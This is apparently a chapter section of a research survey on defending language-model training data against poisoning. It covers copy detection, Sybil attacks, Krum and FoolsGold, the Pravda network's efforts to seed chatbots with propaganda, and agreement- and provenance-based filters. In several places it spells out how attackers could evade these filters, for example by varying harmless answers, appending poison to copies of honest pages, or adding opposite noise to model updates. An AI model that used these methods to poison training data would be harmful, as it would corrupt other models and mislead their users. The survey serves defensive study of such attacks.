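
### Recognising copies by their shared mistakes

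Database researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to merge facts from many websites. Their solution resembles how a teacher spots cheating. Two pupils who both give the right answer have probably both done the work, but two who give the same odd wrong answer probably haven't. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this into a formula for the probability that one of two sources copies from the other:

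P(copying) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · T^t · F^f · D^d).

Here t is the number of questions on which the two sources give the same true answer, f the number on which they give the same false answer, and d the number on which they differ. The prior probability of copying is α. The other three quantities are

T = (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + cε), F = ε/(cn + ε − cε), D = 1/(1 − c),

where ε is the chance that a source gets an answer wrong on its own, n is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and c is the share of its answers that a copier copies.

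T, F and D each compare the probability of an observation without copying to its probability with copying. Dong and colleagues used α = 0.2, ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 100 in their main experiment. With these values, the probability that two independent sources give the same wrong answer to a question is ε²/n, or 0.04 per cent. If one copies from the other, the probability is about 16 per cent, so a shared false answer multiplies the odds of copying by 400. A shared true answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by five.

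The table applies the formula to two sources that each answer ten questions.

| Answers of the two sources | Probability of copying |
|---|---|
| Ten the same and true | 61% |
| Nine the same and true, one the same and false | 99.8% |
| Eight the same and true, two the same and false | Over 99.99% |
| Seven the same and true, three different | 0.7% |

The first figure is fairly high because the sources are assumed to be wrong one time in five, so it is a little surprising for both to get the same ten answers right. If they were wrong only one time in a hundred, ten shared true answers would raise the probability only from 20 to 21 per cent.

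Suppose a developer has three almanacs, A, B and C, and C's publisher copied everything from B. A is wrong on one question, and B is wrong on two others. A majority vote reproduces B's answers, so it gets two questions wrong. The formula gives a 0.7 per cent probability that A and B are related, and the same for A and C, but over 99.99 per cent for B and C.

Dong and colleagues then discount the copier's vote to 1 − cP, where P is the probability of copying. C's vote counts for 0.2, because a copier might have looked up one answer in five for itself. B's wrong answers still win by 1.2 votes to 1. Detecting the copy adds no information, so three almanacs with one copy are little better than two. If a fourth, independent almanac agreed with A, a simple vote would tie at two each, but the discounted vote would favor the right answer by about 2 to 1.2.

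The formula also requires the developer to know which answers are false. If the developer took the majority's answers as true, B and C would seem to share ten true answers, and the probability of copying would drop to 61 per cent. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the copying, recount the votes, and repeat both steps until the answers stop changing. They warn that the first round must already allow for copying, because otherwise a much-copied source wins the first vote and its copies then appear to share only true answers.

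### Tests on bookshops, flights and share prices

Dong and colleagues tried to work out who wrote 1,263 computer-science books from 24,364 listings by 877 online bookshops. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote was right on 71 of them. Allowing for copying raised that to 83, and also weighting each shop by its estimated accuracy raised it to 87. Popularity was a poor guide to quality, as a vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right on 58 books.

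Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, studied 38 websites with flight information and 55 with stock prices. On flights, the most common answer was right 86.4 per cent of the time. When only 50 to 60 per cent of the sites agreed on it, it was right only half the time, because some wrong values had spread by copying. They found five groups of flight sites that appeared to share data. Keeping one site from each group raised the accuracy of the most common answer to 92.7 per cent. On stock prices, the same step raised it only from 90.8 to 92.3 per cent.

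The flight result is the stronger evidence, because the researchers took the true values from the airlines' own websites. For share prices they took a vote among five popular financial sites, which assumes that agreement can be trusted. They also found much of the copying without statistics, by a method closer to checking provenance than to comparing answers. Some sites displayed a partner's logo, and others passed the user's query to another site.

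The original copy-detection method compares every pair of sources on every question, which becomes slow with many sources. In *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues made it 100 to 1,000 times faster by first checking the shared values most likely to be false and stopping once the evidence was clear. Other researchers have extended the idea beyond copying to more general correlations between sources, according to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015).

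### What copy detection needs

Copy detection could in principle find shared origins that the text comparisons in the previous section miss, because reformatting a page leaves its factual mistakes in place. However, all of these experiments used structured records, in which each source fills in the same fields. Even then, Li and colleagues had to match by hand 333 differently named fields for share prices, which reduced them to 153. A developer with web text would first have to extract comparable claims from prose, and most documents don't answer the same questions.

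Copy detection also depends on detectable mistakes. A document that pairs a trigger phrase with gibberish contains no claim that another source could contradict.

Common mistakes cause the opposite problem by making independent sources look like copies. The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over n possibilities. If one myth accounts for half of all wrong answers, two independent sources that are both wrong will give the same answer about a quarter of the time, not one time in 100. A shared wrong answer then multiplies the odds of copying by about 16 instead of 400. Dong and colleagues propose corrections for uneven errors, but these require an estimate of how common each mistake is.

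### When one party runs many sources

Dong and colleagues also tested their method against deliberate falsification. They simulated 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent, and added false sources that all gave the same wrong answer to the targeted questions. On the remaining questions, one false source answered on its own, while the others copied from it some of the time and otherwise answered at random. They kept adding false sources until the wrong answer won, up to a limit of 1,000.

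| Behaviour on the other questions | False sources needed to change one answer | False sources needed to change several answers |
|---|---|---|
| The others copy everything from the first | Over 1,000 | |
| First is wrong half the time, others copy 80% of its answers | About 500 | |
| First is wrong half the time, others copy 50% of its answers | 6 | At most 100, for 50 answers |
| First is always right, others copy 80% of its answers | 4 | Over 700, for 5 answers |

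The method easily defeats an attacker who makes exact copies, but six sources that vary their other answers can beat it because disagreements lower the calculated probability of copying. Two sources that share one planted falsehood but disagree on four harmless questions have a 14 per cent probability of copying, below the 20 per cent the calculation started with. The attacker can produce these disagreements with almost no effort.

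A Sybil source is one of many apparently separate sources that a single party runs. The term comes from John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which studied networks that protect data by storing copies on several computers. This protection works only if the computers belong to different people. Douceur proved that, under realistic conditions, a network can't ensure this without a central authority to certify identities. The network could require each participant to solve a puzzle, to show that a real computer is behind each name, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can answer for ten names. If the network doesn't test everyone at once, the attacker can reuse the same computer to pass as any number of participants. Having existing members vouch for new ones also fails once the attacker controls enough members.

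Websites are a particularly cheap form of identity. If a domain name costs $10 a year, an attacker can run 150 sites for a year for $1,500 in domain fees. Under the rule of trusting an image and caption that appear on many websites, an attacker's success would then depend mostly on how many domains they can afford. The problem is smaller for a developer who buys five corpora from five known institutions, since the developer can check who they are. But those institutions may have filled their corpora from the same open web, where nobody checks who owns each site.

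### Whether to trust similar sources

Federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a coordinator, has produced two opposite responses to this problem. One, a 2017 method called Krum, chooses the update closest to its nearest neighbours, on the assumption that honest updates cluster together. Like the discrepancy filter described earlier, Krum needs a clean majority. If an attacker registers enough extra participants and has them all send the same update, those updates will form the tightest cluster and Krum will choose one of them.

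Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, proposed FoolsGold, a method that adds up each participant's updates over time, measures the angle between every pair of totals, and reduces the influence of participants whose totals point in nearly the same direction. They reasoned that Sybils all push the model towards one goal, while honest participants have different data and push it in different directions. FoolsGold can work even when Sybils outnumber honest participants. But it doesn't catch a lone attacker, whose updates don't resemble anyone else's, and it penalises honest participants who happen to have similar data.

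Attackers have found ways around both methods. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed that attackers can keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones and still do harm. With about a fifth of the participants, they planted backdoors in small image classifiers despite Krum and similar defences. Against FoolsGold, Fung and colleagues themselves described how two Sybils could disguise a shared goal. One sends a + z and the other sends a − z, where a is the harmful update and z is random noise at right angles to it. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is

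(|a|² − |z|²) / (|a|² + |z|²).

If two malicious participants add opposite noise to the same harmful update, and the noise is as large as the update, the cosine similarity between their submissions is zero and they look unrelated. The noise cancels when the coordinator adds the submissions together, leaving twice the harmful update. Fung and colleagues reduced this risk in their defense, FoolsGold, by comparing only the parts of the model that matter most to its output. Xie and colleagues later got past FoolsGold in *DBA* (2020) by splitting a backdoor's trigger into pieces and giving each malicious participant a different piece.

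Krum works best when honest participants resemble each other, whereas FoolsGold works best when they differ. Honest training corpora don't consistently fit either case, since they may differ widely or come from the same crawl. A developer could still reasonably give similar corpora less weight when counting votes, though this would penalise some honest suppliers. But it would be a mistake to treat dissimilar corpora as independent, since an attacker can easily make its corpora differ.

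### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material, is probably the best-documented attempt to manufacture agreement on the web. It is not connected to the newspaper Pravda. The network started in 2022 and has at least 150 domains in 46 languages, aimed at 49 countries, according to The Daily Declaration (2025), which relays figures from the misinformation tracker NewsGuard and the non-profit American Sunlight Project. Meduza (2025) reported that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites collect stories from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

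Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder reported that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project argued in February 2025 that the network's main target was therefore probably AI models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning an effort to make language models more likely to repeat a certain narrative. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about the network's German site, which had published over 800,000 articles in three years and took 80 per cent of its sources from Telegram channels. This evidence of intent is circumstantial, and the American Sunlight Project's researchers themselves wrote only of "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet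 with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

Whether this works matters more than the intent behind it. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the stories in 33 per cent of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counting answers that repeated a story in order to flag it as disinformation.

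In their own audit, the researchers ran 13 prompts several times each on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. All 34 answers citing Pravda sites came from ten prompts that NewsGuard had written or that closely matched stories on those sites, and none came from the other three, which covered widely debunked claims. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite these sites because of "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

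Later audits found very different rates.

| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported false or contested claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, from widely debunked to very obscure | 5% |
| Samokhodskyi, 2026, four Western models | Seven well-documented facts about the war in Ukraine | 0% |
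| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by another Russian group, r-FBI | About 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% |

The third audit is from *I tested Russia's AI* by Samokhodskyi, who founded the research initiative Policy Genome. The fourth, by the British think tank Demos, covered 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The last is from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The rates don't show a trend, since the audits used different models and different definitions of repeating a claim. They do suggest that the choice of topic matters a great deal, because the lowest rate was on subjects with plenty of good coverage and the highest was on subjects that GDI had chosen for their lack of it.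 The 70 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a typical user sees.

In a data void, most of the sources on a question come from the attacker, however clean the rest of the web is. A propagandist can create a void by inventing an event, because nobody else will have written about it until a fact-checker notices. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that voids can be artificial. The two explanations can therefore both be true, since the network may well be aimed at chatbots and succeed mainly where no other sources cover the question.

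### Live search and training

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because it just found a page that makes it through live search or because similar pages were in its training data. A search provider can remove the site immediately, but a claim learned in training may remain until the developer retrains the model.

Most of the evidence points to live search. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually just retrieved it. Between October and December 2025, Claude provided almost 10 per cent of the referrals to one site in the network, according to 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. Demos and GDI both describe their findings as a retrieval problem.

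A change in training data need not make a chatbot cite any particular site. It would more likely lead the chatbot to make a false claim without a source. This weakens Alyukov and colleagues' argument that if grooming had worked, chatbots would cite Pravda sites in response to all kinds of prompts. Their audit also used public chatbots that combine search with what the model has learned. Asking one model the same questions with search on and off would separate the two more cleanly.

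Samokhodskyi asked six models seven questions in each of three languages. The Chinese model DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but adopted the Kremlin's terms in two of its seven Russian answers. He thinks this may come from training on Russian-language data, but the sample is small, and DeepSeek's developer might also have influenced the answers in other ways. Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers. In one recorded case, though, Alice first produced an accurate answer about the killings in Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal, which looks like deliberate control by the developer rather than the effect of poisoned data.

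Assuming an average of 500 tokens per article, the network's 3.6 million articles could contribute 1.8 billion tokens to pretraining, or roughly 0.03 per cent of the 5.9 trillion used for Olmo 3. Graf and colleagues shifted small models' preferences between companies with about three times that share. The estimate is generous, because filters would remove some of the articles and deduplication would remove many of the copies. Deduplication would not remove translations, but they would be spread over 46 languages.

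Volný's article cites the 250-document result of Souly and colleagues, which concerned an invented trigger. That result doesn't transfer directly to propaganda about who invaded Ukraine, because a great deal of clean text covers that question. Small numbers of documents are a more plausible threat in a data void, where no clean text covers the topic.

GDI suggests excluding sites on a regularly updated list, based on evidence that a hostile state runs them. This method doesn't rely on counting how many sites agree, but somebody has to identify each new site, and the operators can register another domain whenever they lose one. Exclusion also misses claims that have spread to other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), produced with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found links to the network's sites among Wikipedia's sources. A developer who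 blocked all 150 domains could still collect their claims from Wikipedia, without any sign of where they came from.

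## Agreement between corpora as a sign of quality

Copying and propaganda can make a false claim look well supported, but agreement between corpora might still help tell good text from bad. The most direct test of this on training corpora is MixMinMatch, which Alrashed and Orabona released in December 2025. It is also the method behind the earlier figures on shared text in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. MixMinMatch keeps a document only if at least two corpora contain near-copies of it. Models trained on the documents that passed did slightly better than models trained on the best single corpus. But the experiment included no poisoned data, and the rule has some worrying properties against an attacker.

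### How MixMinMatch counts votes

The method reuses the machinery of deduplication, which most developers run anyway. It has four steps.

1. Mix the corpora. The developer collects public corpora in one language and labels each document with its source. Alrashed and Orabona also wrote new quality filters for Arabic, because the usual ones assume English. C4's filter, for example, rejects most Arabic lines because it expects them to end in English punctuation.
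2. Fingerprint each document with MinHash, the technique behind the earlier comparison. It applies a hash function to all of a document's five-character strings and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result equals the share of their combined strings that appears in both. Repeating this with 112 hash functions gives the 112 numbers in the fingerprint.
3. Cluster the near-duplicates. The method divides each fingerprint into 14 bands of eight numbers and links any two documents that match on a whole band.
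4. Match across sources. The method keeps one document from each cluster, the first it processed, and counts how many different corpora contributed to the cluster. It drops the document if the count is one.

If two documents share a fraction s of their combined strings, the probability that step 3 links them directly is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

MinHash with 14 bands of 8 hashes has a 5 per cent chance of matching two pages with a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. The chance is 56 per cent at a similarity of 0.7 and 92 per cent at 0.8. A page's count is the number of corpora that contain it, so a page that appears 1,000 times in one corpus and nowhere else has a count of one.

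### The scores

Alrashed and Orabona followed a procedure that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) designed for building *FineWeb2*, a multilingual corpus. They trained a separate model of 1.46 billion parameters on each version of each language's data, with about 29 billion tokens and the same settings every time. If a corpus was larger than that, they took a random sample that preserved its mix of sources. They then tested the models on general knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning and language understanding. They rescaled each test result as

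(raw score − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the score from random guessing, and averaged within each of the four categories before averaging across them. A score of 0 therefore means guessing and 1 means perfection.

| Training data | Arabic | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single source | 0.154 | 0.080 | 0.194 |
| All sources, deduplicated | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.203 |
| Documents in at least two sources | 0.161 | 0.087 | 0.204 |
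| All sources, minus documents found only in the best one | 0.144 | Not reported | 0.191 |
| Documents in at least two sources, ignoring the best one's vote | 0.152 | 0.087 | 0.203 |

The best single sources were ArabicWeb24 for Arabic, CulturaX for Hindi and FineWeb-2 for Turkish. The matched documents did better in all three languages, but the gains were small. If every test had been multiple choice with four options, the Arabic improvement would be from 36.6 to 37.1 per cent of questions answered correctly.

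Alrashed and Orabona report one training run for each corpus, so it is hard to tell how much chance contributes to a difference this size. They point out that the matched Arabic data equalled or beat the baseline at every checkpoint after 10 billion tokens. But checkpoints from one run share the same starting parameters and data order, so they are not independent tests. In an earlier study of deduplication, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained three copies of their smaller model on each dataset with different random seeds to see how much the results varied. Alrashed and Orabona chose benchmarks that earlier work had found to be fairly stable, which helps a little.

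### How much of the gain comes from agreement

Using several sources and requiring them to agree are separate changes, so the fairest test of agreement compares the matched documents with the full deduplicated mixture. Agreement added 0.008 in Arabic and 0.001 in Turkish, and lost 0.002 in Hindi. Only the Arabic difference looks large enough to matter. The paper's conclusion reports that the matched documents gave relative improvements of 4 to 11 per cent over single sources, but the 11 per cent figure is for the unfiltered Hindi mixture. The matched Hindi documents improved on the baseline by about 8 per cent.

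The Hindi comparison may slightly disadvantage the rule. The matched Hindi set contained about 27 billion tokens, a little less than the training budget, so the model probably trained on some documents twice.

The versions that discount the best source give better evidence that agreement signals quality, because they test whether the gains came only from documents that the strongest corpus had and the others lacked. Without those documents, the reduced Turkish mixture fell to 0.191, below the baseline, while the matched Turkish documents scored 0.203 even with the best source's vote ignored. Ignoring that vote made no difference in Hindi. In Arabic, the matched documents dropped to 0.152, roughly level with the baseline, but beat the reduced mixture by 0.008. Agreement between weaker corpora therefore seems to select text about as good as the best corpus, or a little better.

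The matched Arabic documents also beat FineWeb2-HQ, a corpus that other researchers selected by scoring documents with a trained model. Scoring takes more computation as the corpus grows, whereas the vote count is a by-product of deduplication. Alrashed and Orabona suggest using the vote first and a model afterwards, but they haven't tried this.

### Votes by filters on the same crawl

Multilingual C4, CulturaX, FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 all process snapshots of Common Crawl. When two of them contain the same page, both probably took it from the same archive and filtered it separately. Finding the page in a second corpus therefore shows that it passed another team's filters, not that another author or website supports what it says.

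Corpora sometimes agree because one took text from another, as when CulturaX inherited pages from multilingual C4. Text found only in those two sources makes up 17 per cent of the matched Arabic tokens. In Hindi, the largest pair is CulturaX and the "unverified" part of the Sangraha corpus, with 15 per cent of the matched text. According to *IndicLLMSuite* (2024), the paper on Sangraha, that part consists of cleaned text from CulturaX and one other corpus. Surviving this extra round of cleaning may be some evidence of the documents' quality, but any poison in CulturaX could easily have passed into Sangraha.

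ArabicWeb24 shows the opposite problem. It was the strongest single Arabic corpus, but it kept 94 per cent of its documents in the joint deduplication. Alrashed and Orabona's counts imply that only about 28 per cent of its documents had a near-copy elsewhere, so the agreement rule discards roughly 70 per cent of the corpus.

LightOn, the company behind ArabicWeb24, started from 6.5 terabytes of compressed files from an Arabic web crawl. If other teams never processed those files, they had no chance to vote on many of the pages. If they did process them, their filters rejected text that turned out to be useful, perhaps because of rules designed for English. Either way, a missing vote is weak evidence against a page. Alrashed and Orabona acknowledge that the lack of corpora to corroborate ArabicWeb24 is a weakness and propose weighting the votes in future.

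### Repetition as waste and as a signal

Earlier researchers treated repeated text mainly as waste. Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4. Much of the near-duplicate text there came from templates that differed only in details such as place names and dates. Lee and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the original corpus and on deduplicated versions. When the model trained on the original corpus generated text without a prompt, more than 1 per cent of its tokens belonged to long passages copied from the training data. Deduplication reduced this share about tenfold, and the models trained on deduplicated text predicted new text as well as the original model or better.

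This doesn't contradict MixMinMatch, which also trains on one copy of each document. The disagreement is over whether to use the number of copies before discarding the extras. Penedo and colleagues found that moderate repetition is a good sign. In their French data, quality filters removed an unusually large share of both the documents that appeared only once and the most heavily repeated ones. They then trained up to ten times on documents from duplicate clusters of the sizes that the filters had removed least, which generally improved the models. The filters are an imperfect judge of quality, but training models on documents from clusters of different sizes showed a similar pattern.

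Other developers have reached different compromises. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes deduplicating each Common Crawl snapshot separately, which leaves several copies of pages that appear in more than one snapshot. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) records how often each document occurs as one of many quality signals. It reports that frequent documents are often better but notes that published evidence is limited. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, gives more weight to documents from larger clusters but caps the weight for very large clusters because they are likely to be spam.

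The cap is sensible because large clusters usually contain repeated advertisements, licence templates and similar text, as *Zyda-2* (2024) found. One cluster of nearly a million low-quality documents had passed the filter of DCLM, a widely used corpus. *K2-V2* (2025) nevertheless uses a document ten times if it has more than 1,000 duplicates, though it calls duplication "only an indirect indicator of quality".

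### Poison that gains votes

Nobody appears to have published a test of an agreement filter against deliberate poisoning. Carlini and colleagues proposed such a filter for images but did not test it. MixMinMatch's benchmark scores don't show whether agreement filters stop poisoning, because ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. The calculations below are therefore analysis, not experimental results.

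Suppose an attacker plants pages on the open web, four corpora process the same crawl, and each corpus's filters keep 5.5 per cent of the planted pages, as in the estimate by Graf and colleagues. The number of planted pages that reach the model then depends on whether the four sets of filters tend to keep the same ones.

| | Filters decide independently | Filters always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pages that enter the full mixture | 20.3% | 5.5% |
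| Planted pages that get two or more votes | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| Effect of the two-vote rule on poison in a fixed training budget | 3.7 times less | 3.3 times more |

The last row adjusts for the matched set being smaller. Matched Arabic text has 54 billion tokens and the full mixture has 178 billion, so each document that passes is 3.3 times as likely to be in a training sample of fixed size. If the filters tend to agree, the rule removes clean text and raises the proportion of poison in what remains.

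Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, provide some evidence on how real filters treat such pages. They tested the output of tools that website owners use to trap or mislead AI crawlers. One of these, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors. A public filtering pipeline for code kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code samples, compared with 95.0 per cent of raw code from GitHub. Among samples checked by hand, 66.5 per cent had defects before filtering and 65.2 per cent afterwards, so the filter hardly distinguished defective samples from sound ones.

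They also collected pages that Common Crawl had stored from a blogger's home-made crawler trap, which serves randomly generated text. FineWeb's filters kept 69.1 per cent of these pages and C4's kept 63.6 per cent, so at least 32.7 per cent must have passed both and would have received two votes. Whether a page passed depended largely on its formatting. In a rebuilt version of the trap, removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut the share that passed from 91.9 to 16.4 per cent for FineWeb's filters and from 49.2 to 7.4 per cent for C4's. The filters are public, so an attacker can test pages against them before planting any.

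For three published poisoning attacks, the filtering pipelines kept poisoned examples and their clean counterparts at rates that differed by no more than 6.4 percentage points. A second filter's output therefore provides little evidence about whether a document is poisoned.

Agreement between corpora would work better against poison that changes every time a crawler visits. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, and Common Crawl's 14 captures of it contained 14 different documents. Its text would therefore differ between corpora built from different snapshots, but would still match in corpora built from the same one. Nepenthes, another crawler trap, always serves the same text at a given address, so its pages could match across snapshots too.

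Weighting documents by their number of copies could help an attacker further. Under K2-V2's weights, 25 poisoned documents with more than 1,000 near-copies each would appear a total of 250 times in training. As with the repeated pages discussed earlier, it is unclear whether these 250 appearances would have the same effect as 250 different documents.

### Poison in one corpus alone

The rule works best against a dishonest supplier or an intruder who adds documents to a single corpus. Nothing in the other corpora resembles those documents, so each has only one vote and the rule deletes them all, even if there are a million. Comparing average error, by contrast, can miss a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus.

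A careful supplier could get around the rule by adding poison to a copy of an honest page, so that the copy joins the honest copies' cluster and shares their votes. If the page contains N different five-character strings and the added passage contributes M new ones, the two versions have a similarity of N/(N + M), which stays at 0.8 or above as long as M is no more than a quarter of N. A page of 4,000 characters could therefore carry roughly 1,000 characters of poison and probably still join the cluster. Only one version from the cluster goes into the training set, and MixMinMatch keeps the first copy it processes, so it would keep the poisoned version if the supplier's corpus came first. A developer could prevent this by keeping only passages that also appear in a second source, but this would take more computation.

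A fixed threshold of two votes also gets weaker as the developer adds corpora. Suppose one attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of corrupting each corpus and puts the same documents into every corpus it corrupts. The chance that at least two corpora contain the poison is 2.3 per cent with five corpora, 4.4 per cent with seven and 8.6 per cent with ten. With ten, relying on a single corpus would be safer. The threshold therefore has to rise with the number of sources to keep its protection. One party can also easily supply extra votes by publishing several corpora under different names.

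A higher threshold leaves much less data. A majority of the seven Arabic corpora means four votes, and only about 8.5 billion of the 178 billion tokens have that many, less than a third of what Alrashed and Orabona used to train each small model.

### Honest pages with only one source

The two-vote rule already discards about 70 per cent of the deduplicated Arabic text. It removes the largest share from sources that overlap least with the others. FinePDFs, the corpus of text from PDF files, contributed about 670,000 documents to the full mixture, but only 5,551 had a match in another corpus, so the rule would remove more than 99 per cent of them. CulturaX, which is derived from another corpus in the collection, appears in more of the matched text than any other source.

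Keeping only text that appears in several corpora may be acceptable as a quality filter, since the matched data trained slightly better Arabic models. It is counterproductive for security, however, because it favours text whose sources are least independent. It could remove the only legitimate page on a specialised subject while keeping an attacker's page that several pipelines took from the same crawl.

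Counting upstream origins instead of corpora would address this but leave very little data. If ArabicWeb24 also draws on Common Crawl, a match between different origins must involve FinePDFs or the 101 Billion Arabic Words dataset. Matched text involving those two comes to at most 0.64 billion tokens, or about 0.4 per cent of the full mixture. If ArabicWeb24 comes from a separate crawl, the maximum rises to about 11 billion tokens, or 6 per cent.

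## Checking data against an outside reference

Requiring matches from separate upstream origins would leave a developer with very little text. The developer could instead check data against a reference that isn't another training corpus, such as a few hundred verified examples, a database of established facts or a language model's judgement. Konstantinov and Lampert's trusted reference set worked this way, and it helped even when most of the sources were corrupt. But the check is useful only if the attacker can't also corrupt the reference, and some references that researchers have tried come from the same place as the data.

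### Filtering groups of data by provenance

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, used provenance records to decide which data to test together. They designed the method for systems that keep retraining on data from many devices or user accounts. An attacker can probably compromise only some of these, so poisoned data should come in groups with a shared origin. The method has four steps.

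1. Divide the untrusted data into groups by a recorded feature, such as the device, account or firmware version.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
3. Test both models on a trusted set, which people have verified or which comes from a tightly controlled source.
4. If the model without the group is more accurate, discard the group for good. Then repeat with the next group.

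An older method, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests data points one at a time. A single poisoned point barely changes a model, but a hundred points from one device may change it a lot, so testing whole groups makes the damage easier to measure. It also requires far fewer training runs.

The reference is the trusted set, which can come from a separate source from the untrusted data. In the experiments, it consisted of clean points of the same kind as the honest devices sent, which is the ideal case. The first attack took legitimate points, flipped their labels and moved them towards the other class. Without a defence, two dishonest devices using this attack cut accuracy by about 20 per cent. The filter needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, and with 280 its results were close to those of a model trained without poison. Against a second attack, on images of handwritten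 digits, 90 trusted points were enough for a large improvement.

The table shows some of the results for the first attack. The task has two classes, so guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

| Points per device | Devices compromised | All poison removed | No defence | Group filter | Calibrated RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.4% | 50.6% |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
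| 50 | 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 70 | 10% | 92.9% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| 70 | 70% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 50.0% |

The group filter recovered much of the lost accuracy in cases where RONI recovered almost none. But in the second row it did worse than no defence, presumably because it discarded honest devices. The filter removes a group if doing so raises accuracy at all, and with 120 trusted points a single changed answer moves accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. A higher threshold would protect honest devices, but would also let an attacker do damage up to that threshold.

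The results for heavily compromised systems are inconsistent. With half the devices compromised, the filter reached 83.3 per cent accuracy at 50 points per device, but in another experiment with 100 points per device it no longer helped. Using a trusted set this way is less effective when most of the data is poisoned, because removing one group leaves a model still trained mostly on poison, so the test shows little difference. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest starting instead with a model trained on trusted data and adding one source at a time, but they left this to future work.

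They also proposed a version for developers who have no trusted data, in which the other groups serve as the reference. The method splits each group's data in half, using one half for training and the other for testing. When it examines a group, it removes that group's data from both halves, so that poisoned test data can't hide the harm done by poisoned training data. In a simulation with 200 clean points and 30 poisoned ones from a single source, removing the poison from training moved the model's decision boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. With the poison still in the test data, the better model scored 78 per cent and the poisoned one 82 per cent, so the source would have passed. With the poison removed from the test data too, accuracy rose from 82 to 93 per cent and the method caught the source.

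The same example suggests how two sources could defeat the method. If both contain the same poison, one source's poison stays in the test data while the method examines the other. In the simulation, poison making up 13 per cent of the data was enough to reverse the result. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources are independent and left collusion to future work, and the simulation is the only evidence for this attack.

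Both versions test for a loss of ordinary accuracy, so they would probably miss a backdoor. Removing the poisoned group also removes its honest data, which may lower accuracy and make the group look valuable. The test also takes a lot of compute for language models, because each group requires its own training run. A developer could run it on small models, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison, so the results might understate the danger.

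### Voting between time slices

A developer with only one source can compare that source's data from different periods. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) did this in *Casting out Demons* for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. Cretu and colleagues assumed that any particular attack shows up only briefly, so most periods should be free of it.

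They recorded about 500 hours of traffic to three servers. They cut the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each, giving 100 models. Each model then labelled every packet (a small unit of network data) in the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal. If the share of "abnormal" votes exceeded a threshold V, they removed the packet. They trained the final detector on what was left and tested it on the last 100 hours.

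An attack gets through if too many slices contain it. If a fraction p of the models have learned to accept the attack, the other 1 − p vote against it, so the vote removes it only if

1 − p > V.

The best values for the threshold V were between 0.15 and 0.45. At 0.15, the vote can remove an attack that appears in up to 85 per cent of the slices, so the method doesn't need most slices to be clean. It also discards any honest packet that more than 15 per cent of the models flag as unusual. That may be tolerable for web traffic, which is repetitive, but the same rule would remove a great deal of ordinary prose.

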